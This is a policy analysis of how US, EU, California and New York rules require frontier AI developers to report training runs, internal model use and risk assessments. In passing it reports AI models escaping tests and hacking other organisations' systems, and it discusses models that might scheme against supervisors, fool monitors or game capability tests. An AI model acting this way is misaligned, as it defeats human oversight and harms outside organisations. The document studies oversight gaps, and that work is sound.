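The same total can also produce very different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word in the data). The run in the example could therefore train a model of one trillion parameters on 26 trillion tokens, or a model half that size on twice as much text. The total does not show which model was trained, or whether the text included virology papers or computer code.

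A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance, a company could train a model that performs as well as the one in the example with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and would not have to report it. Meanwhile, as chips become cheaper, more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable.

How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. Under the proposed rule, a false alarm would have meant some extra paperwork for a company. If crossing 10^26 operations led to a ban or a long delay, the same false alarm would do much more harm. Compute is therefore a better basis for deciding who must notify the government than for deciding who may train a model. A missed alarm is harder to excuse than a false one, which is a reason to set a notification threshold low. The European Union's threshold is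 10^25, a tenth of the American one.

### What companies could share before training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", as appropriate, and to share with governments what they could not safely publish. Belfield's paper, published in January 2025, the month the order was revoked, lists eight kinds of information that could fulfil this commitment. The table compares them with the order and Commerce's proposal. Commerce could also have asked about topics beyond those it named.

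| Information | Named by the order or the proposal? | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Only whether a run falls within the next six months | Left open |
| Expected compute | Only whether it exceeds 10^26 | Left open |
| Description of the training data | No | Left open |
| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | No | Left open |
| How the company will watch for risks during training | No | The public, without details that expose weaknesses |
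| The cluster's location, owner, energy source and capacity | Location and capacity, if the cluster is large enough | The public, or only governments if publication would raise the risk of attack |
| Security measures | Yes | The public learns that they are adequate; governments get the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | No, only the results | The public |

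For the items left open, Belfield compares the benefits of publication with the commercial harm. If a company announced the dates of its training run, schools and job centres could prepare for a more capable model, but competitors could bring their own releases forward to an earlier date. A description of the data might reveal what the company had paid for, or give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Belfield does not say which consideration should take priority, so the paper is more useful as a list of points to negotiate than as a draft rule.

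Officials could also check the reported dates, compute, data and expected capabilities against one another. The chips in the example could perform at most 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the company gave the same chips and dates but reported only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would be claiming to use 13% of their capacity, and an official could ask why. The check would catch a careless or clumsy report, but not false figures that were consistent with one another.

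Belfield expects companies to object to the burden, but replies that they must already have all this information to plan an expensive, months-long run. Companies may also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals can tell each other. Belfield thinks publishing the information or giving it to a government should not raise this problem, but sharing it privately with selected competitors might.

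One advantage of Belfield's list over Commerce's is that companies would report their testing plans before training. If a company says then that an outside group will have six weeks with the model, anyone can later check whether the group got them. A company that names no outside testers, or gives them only a few days, will face questions while it can still change the plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

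A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would make reporting compulsory again, this time by statute. Its sponsors, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte, took it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but adds together the original training run and any substantial later training. Commerce's proposal referred to a single "training run", so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on post-training could have argued that neither run reached the threshold. Under the bill, the combined total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed it.

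A company's duties increase with its size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

| What the developer provides | Which developers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with names, offices, owners and contacts | Large | Before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, then every year | Commerce, which publishes a list of companies |
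| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large | Within a year of the law, or 90 days after becoming large if that is later | The public |
| Report on a model's uses, risk assessments and results | All | Before or at the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Commerce, in confidence |
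| Report of a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control | All | Within 72 hours | Commerce, in confidence |
| Outside audit of whether it follows its framework | Large | Every year | The public and government, with redactions |
| Outside assessment of whether its precautions are adequate | Very large | At least every six months | Commerce; the public gets a redacted copy |

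If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Breaches of the reporting duties can cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill's reporting section does not require notice of a planned training run. A large developer would have to register before training, but the registration covers only the company, not its models. In the worked example, Commerce would know in April that the company existed and who owned it. Commerce might first learn about the model from a quarterly summary, once staff were using it, or from the release report. For a very large developer, the outside assessors could find out sooner because they would have continuing access to its staff and systems.

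In return, the secretary of commerce could act on what officials learned by suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that section 4.2 of the 2023 order did not grant. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But Commerce would find it hard to show such a risk from a half-trained model it had not heard of. Adding the earlier proposal's six-month notice to the bill would fix this with little added burden.

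The bill also allows Commerce to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. Commerce could therefore exempt harmless models if cheaper chips brought them above the threshold. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with compute below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was introduced on 23 July and referred that day to two House committees, and LegiScan showed no further action in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September,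 none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that the change could bring a federal standard.

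## The European Union's notification duty and model reports

The European Union already requires the kind of advance notice that Commerce proposed and that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a compute threshold. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

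### When a developer must notify

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and post-training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model comparably capable.

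The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers can know this ahead of time because they reserve computing power in advance, according to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede its articles), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect a developer to estimate the total computing power before the large pre-training run begins.

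Suppose the earlier example of a run on 50,000 chips took place in 2026, when the duty was in force, and the company approved it on 20 March and started it on 1 July. The company knew at approval that the run's total would be 16 times the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the notification would be due two weeks later, on 3 April, 89 days before training started. If the two weeks began only when the run reached the threshold, the notification would be due on 20 July, because the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach 10^25 on 6 July, after 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days.

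Commerce's quarterly timetable would have given 77 days' notice of the same run, and none if the company had approved it on 20 April. The European deadline depends on when the company approves the run, so approval on 20 April would mean notification by 4 May. But the company could dispute when its plan became firm, as it could under Commerce's proposal.

The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which may be little more than a compute estimate.

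A developer can contest the classification in the notification itself by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Before training, it has only forecasts to support this because there are no test results yet. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. No individual notification or contested classification appears to have become public, although the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

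### The Framework and the Model Report

Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's Safety and Security chapter. Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI have also signed it.

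Meta declined to sign the Code. It has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in some other way that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signatories produce a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk in general, and Safety and Security Model Reports, each covering a particular model.

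| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | When the company tests models during development, what level of risk it accepts, which safeguards it plans, who is responsible, and when it expects a model to reach a higher level of risk | The model's design, training and abilities; test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test; safeguards; any outside evaluations; the reasons for going ahead |
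| When it is due | Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the company has good reason and sends an interim report |
| Who sees the full text | The AI Office, within five working days of its completion | The AI Office |
| What the public sees | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary on the same condition, with an outline of the risk assessment and safeguards |
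| When it changes | After a review at least once a year, or sooner if needed | When the company has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models |

The company can remove commercially sensitive details from the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

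In the example, the AI Office would have the Framework in early May, almost two months before training. If the company released the model on 1 November, it could submit the Model Report that day, or submit an interim report that day and the Model Report three weeks later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the public may already be using it when the AI Office receives the Model Report, which is more informative than the Framework.

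The Model Report is also easier to check than a Framework. An official who reads samples of a model's answers may notice that the testers gave up too early or asked easy questions, which a score would not show. However, the company runs the tests and draws the samples. It also runs lighter tests during development, at points it sets in advance, but the Code does not require it to send the AI Office those results as they come in.

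Companies also make many of the judgements that the documents depend on. They define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards. Companies also decide whether a change to a model is large enough to require a new report. If staff retrain a model every week and gradually connect it to more tools, each change may look minor even when the combined change is significant.

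### The AI Office's powers and their first use

For the first year, the AI Office had to rely on cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission held "four to five meetings" with the company about the model without agreeing on access. OpenAI, by contrast, approached the Commission and offered access to a new model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office had its powers, it would ensure access to Mythos "if needed".

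Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to:

- demand information and documents from a developer;
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, including access to source code;
- require a developer to reduce a model's risks;
- require a developer to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it;
- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out.

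The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission lists restriction, withdrawal and recall of models among its powers, and the text of the Act supports this. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, nevertheless told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. He also said that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online. That objection is harder to answer, especially for models with downloadable weights. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raises the related problem that a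 company can say it has shut down one model and switched to another.

The Act does not expressly allow the AI Office to stop a training run. An order to reduce risk might have a similar effect, but early in training the AI Office would face the same lack of evidence as Commerce under the FRONTIER Act.

The Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with its new powers in reserve if talks fail. It began using its power to request information on 24 August 2026. It asked more than 30 companies about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

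By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

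Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In four months, the AI Office had asked for more than companies chose to give, but it is less clear that it could check what it received. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the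 most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself. Meanwhile, the AI Office was seeking experts' advice on evaluating general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop.

Developers may also fail to submit required reports. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit one about an incident in May 2026. Officials may have the power to request information, but it helps only if they have some reason to ask.

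### A model that only its developer uses

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies if the company in the example never sells its model and only its own staff use it.

The case for coverage begins with the Act's rules on AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that make them usable. These rules apply when a company puts a system into service in the EU, including for its own use. For models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, under which a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A model that does real work inside a company nearly always needs such a system, because staff have to connect it to code, data and other tools.

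Recital 97 exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But its next sentence keeps the duties for models with systemic risk, which would include the model in the example. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, though recitals carry less weight than its articles.

The Act also has two research exemptions, which Kwon and Casper read narrowly. The first covers models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so on their reading a model that helps a company build its next commercial product should not qualify. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. On their reading, it should end once the company starts to rely on the system for its work, although there may be no obvious date for this if staff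 adopt a model gradually.

Opponents can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around goods entering a market, so its application to unreleased models is unclear.

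If the company's staff and computers are all in California, it may not have put anything into service in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines other possible links to the EU, including the use of a system's output there, but the provision on output concerns AI systems and does not mention models.

Both sides can find support in the Commission's statements. It told Soares that the duties for an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It told MLex that internal use, including the tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the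 Act, said that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty".

Even a developer that accepts the Act covers its model could argue that it need not submit a Model Report, because the Code ties the report to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models in internal use, the AI Office mainly receives the Framework and reports of serious incidents. This seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market under the Act, it should arguably count under the Code too, and the Model Report would be due when staff start using the model.

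The table shows what the AI Office would receive about the example model under each reading, assuming the company has signed the Code and sells other models in the EU.

| Event | If internal use counts as placing the model on the market | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The company plans the run | Notification within two weeks | The same, on the Commission's view that duties begin with pre-training; the company could dispute it |
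| Staff start to rely on the model | Model Report | Only the company's general Framework |
| Staff connect the model to new tools | Updated Model Report, if the company considers the change material | Nothing about the change |
| The model causes a serious incident | Incident report | Incident report under the Code, though the company could dispute the duty |

The notification matters most in the right-hand column, because the AI Office might not otherwise know that the model existed. Once notified, officials could ask who was using the model and what it could do, although the company might challenge their right to an answer.

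Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could produce the first ruling on these questions. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could act against a developer whose unreleased model had done damage outside the company. That would not mean a developer must send a Model Report on an internal model that has caused no incident.

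## California and New York laws on models used inside the company

California and New York have laws that explicitly cover developers' internal use of their own models, while it is still disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models.

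### Why outsiders see so little

Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of the evidence that users, researchers and journalists gather after a model is released. Internal use also may not have a clear starting date.

The internal version can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. Staff may also let a model read the company's private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite a model's standing instructions and give it a harmful goal, on purpose or by mistake.

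Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined these dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Charnock and colleagues draw on that work for several of the risks they list. A model could exploit its access to weights and training systems, or scheme against the staff who supervise it. A few insiders could also gain great power from a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

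Developers already rely heavily on their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Neither figure measures how much faster the research went or how carefully people checked the model's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Even if such a model were never released, its faults could reach the public, because it could put weaknesses into code or corrupt its successor's training data.

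### What the two laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their wording. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California | New York |
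|---|---|---|
| Reach | No separate clause on where the model is | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, then every two years |
| Published framework | How the company "approaches" ten topics, including risk from internal use | "In detail", how the company "handles" the same topics |
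| Summary of internal risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

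The framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model gets around the people and systems supervising it. Companies write their own frameworks, but the commitments in them are binding. Kodama and Chen note that California can fine a company for breaking them.

The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped control. A model that read customers' private messages without permission would probably not qualify.

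Both laws require a company to summarise "any assessment" of that risk. The company has to follow its own framework, so it cannot avoid assessments altogether, but it has a large say in how often it makes them and how thorough they are. Neither law lists what a summary must contain. The laws also don't require notice of a training run, so the state, like Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, might first hear of a model from a quarterly summary.

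The public can see the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from public records laws in both states. Amendments to California's bill removed internal risk assessments from its public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

### Reports and enforcement so far

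Developers file their California summaries with the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology. No count of the summaries received appears to be public. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report starting in January 2027, but the law requires only that it cover safety incidents, in anonymized form. New York's annual reports start a year later and may include anything the office responsible for them considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

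New York is still building the office that will receive its summaries. The governor signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Registered developers will share the office's running costs, so its budget should depend less on the legislature than most regulators' budgets do.

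No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group was able to make this complaint by comparing OpenAI's public commitment with what the company had published. Nobody outside the company and the state government can check a confidential summary in this way.

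The law also did not cover the best-known failure of internal models so far, in which experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

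California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. If the court agrees, it will confirm that OpenAI follows the practice Kwon and Casper describe in general.

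### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how American and European rules treat internal use. The first is unclear scope. Both state laws require a company to publish a report when it deploys a model, but they define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a report. The company's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively".

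Suppose 2,000 employees use one model to draft emails, while ten researchers let another run all night with permission to start training runs. Only the first use is extensive by headcount, but the second is more dangerous. A company could defend judging whether use is "extensive" by either headcount or danger.

The word does not appear in the clause on quarterly summaries, which covers assessments of any internal use. But a company that considers its internal use limited may not have assessed the risk, and would then have little to summarise.

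Kwon and Casper discuss two replacements. First, a law could apply based on whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This would cover the ten researchers, but the state would have to rely on the company to describe the use honestly. Second, the law could set a limit on the total computing power used to run the model. Companies would find that harder to evade, but it might cover the emails but not the researchers. Any strict line also risks burdening harmless experiments, because the same work can be both research on a model and practical use of it.

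New York's office could use its rulemaking power to define "extensively". In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model meets those definitions, which would help with other parts of the law, but "extensively" is not among the terms it must review.

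### A model that changes every day

The second gap is that the laws rely on assessments at fixed times, while an internal model can change continuously. Customers want a product to stay stable between versions, but a company's own staff can retrain a model every night. They can also copy it and develop each copy for a different job.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a developer that assesses a model in January, then changes it daily throughout February by training it further, connecting it to new tools and altering how staff use it. Suppose the developer sends its summary on 31 January, and each day's training makes the model 1% better at finding flaws in software. By the end of February, the model is about 1.32 times as good at this as it was when the developer sent the summary (1.01^28 ≈ 1.32).

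Suppose also that the developer counts an improvement of 5% as substantial. If it compares each version with the previous day's, no change ever qualifies, but if it uses the version it assessed in January, the model passes the limit on 5 February, because five daily gains of 1% compound to about 5.1%. Whether the company has to assess the model again therefore depends on the baseline, which the laws let the company choose.

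The next summary is due on 30 April, 61 days after the last change. If the company has not reassessed the model by then, it may have nothing new to report.

As the laws are worded, a company's own criteria for substantial changes determine when a modified model needs a new public report, and that report is due only when the company makes the model available to others. If the company kept the model in-house, even a change it called substantial would not trigger a report before the next quarterly one. The criteria are therefore weaker than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe them as a supplement to the quarterly schedule.

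A percentage would also miss some of the most important changes. If staff gave the model access to the training cluster on 10 February, its test scores might not change, but it could do much more damage. Kwon and Casper suggest either new assessments whenever a model passes a capability test or starts a new high-stakes task, or continuous records of changes that officials could inspect. But companies could train models to stay below a test's limit, and officials would need technical staff to understand the records.

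### Needing information in order to ask for it

Kwon and Casper call the third gap information asymmetry and argue that it creates a circular problem for regulators. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, then judges whether the company has complied. For internal models, the facts that would bring a company under the law include how much compute it used, what the model can do and whether staff are using it. The regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

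The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from any developer it covers. But the department would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the company's custody. A company could break the law for years with a powerful internal model, and officials might find out only if an employee told them or the company released it.

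New York's register partly solves this problem. A large developer must give the state its names, its offices, its main owners if it is privately held, and three contacts, and the state publishes a list of registered developers. But like registration under the FRONTIER Act, it covers companies rather than models, so a filing need not show how many internal models a company has. The specific penalty for failing to register is also small. It is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the duty covers.

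The circularity matters less for companies than for models. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, so even without a register, California's officials can probably name nearly all the developers that SB 53 covers. They have no similar way to list the models in use at each developer.

Officials can also use powers from outside AI law. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This shows that officials can demand information from a developer, but the investigation began only after a publicly known attack on another company.

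When a company does report, it sends a summary without the underlying test data or logs, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides an independent way to check it. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 more favourably, as a system that relies on companies to design their own precautions and empowers government to verify their claims, although it says California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For internal use, verification is so far the weaker part of that system. Companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would need other evidence to recognise one, and the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

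California and New York officials could at least compare the summaries they receive and ask about any differences in what a company told each state about the same model. New York's law expressly allows its office to share summaries with other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel. California's law lists the reports that officials may share, and the list does not include these summaries.

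Wider sharing would also raise the risk of leaks. Kwon and Casper accept that this is a legitimate worry, but reply that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already protect companies' secrets.

### What Charnock and colleagues would put in the reports

Charnock and colleagues propose what the summaries should contain, which the laws leave almost undefined. Their list covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, safety testing, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. It includes models that customers can also use, because a public model can still do sensitive work inside the company.

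| Category | Examples | Risk of disclosure | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones; scores on coding and AI research tests; its share of the computing power used to run models internally | Rivals learn of a new model or speed up their own work | Broad comparisons, with some details after a delay | Detailed use of computing power |
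| Usage | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Rivals copy methods; the public learns that supervision is thin | General types of task | Specific systems it works in and how much freedom it has |
| Safety mitigations | How staff monitor it; whether they have tried to make it fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to avoid the safeguards | Training methods and an outline of safeguards | Details of monitors and known weaknesses |
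| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Weak procedures embarrass the company | Outline of policies | Access by particular staff and the details of audits |

If companies will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds some? How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards apply to the internal model? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

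They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They argue that a regular report is better than a chapter in a system card, because a company publishes a system card only when it releases a model and may leave out work unrelated to that model.

They share the worry that companies will be less willing to look for bad results if they have to publish them. They add that a company may use a competitor's poor practices, once published, to excuse its own. Confidential reports should discourage companies less from looking for problems, though a company may fear its regulator's reaction as much as the public's.

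Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments active at any time, but gave this lower priority than how companies use and monitor them. This omission is hard to defend, because officials who do not know which models exist cannot tell whether a report covers all of them. The company would need an inventory to write the report anyway, so sending it to the state would add little work.

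### What the list would achieve without verification

The list would help most with the laws' unclear scope. "Does this model help to train other models?" is much easier to answer than "Do you use it extensively?", and the first question leaves an honest company less room for interpretation. This benefit does not depend on inspections, but a state would have to adopt the definition, since the list is only a proposal.

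The proposal by Charnock and colleagues would narrow the second gap without closing it. Companies would still decide which changes are significant, as they do now, but they would also have to report new uses on privileged tasks, even if they thought their existing safety case covered the risk. In the February example, the company would have to report the model's access to the training cluster if it let the model take on a new task there, but it could still treat the daily 1% improvements as insignificant.

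The information gap would shrink only for companies that answer truthfully. Officials would know much better what to ask, which would weaken the circularity, but they could not be sure that a company had listed every model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify and that companies could understate their risks, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because written claims can later count against them. That is plausible for a model that the company eventually releases, since outsiders can then test whether it matches the earlier description, but less convincing for one that it never releases.

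Some answers are also much easier to disprove than others. Many employees would know whether a company bans a model from changing live systems. Invoices and logs would show how much computing power was used, and an official could ask for them if a figure looked wrong. But a company may wrongly believe that its monitors work well, and its written answer cannot replace a test in which someone attacks the monitors.

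## Early access for government testers in Britain and the United States

Some frontier AI companies have let AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, try to get past their internal monitors, and AISI published early lessons from these attempts in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before public release. Early access lets officials produce their own results instead of relying on the developer's, but no law in either country requires developers to grant it.

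### From pledges in 2023 to agreements with five companies

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that independent experts would help to test their models before release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) after the first AI safety summit that November, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By February 2024 AISI had begun testing unreleased models. In April it agreed with the new US AI Safety Institute to run joint tests, share access to models and exchange staff.

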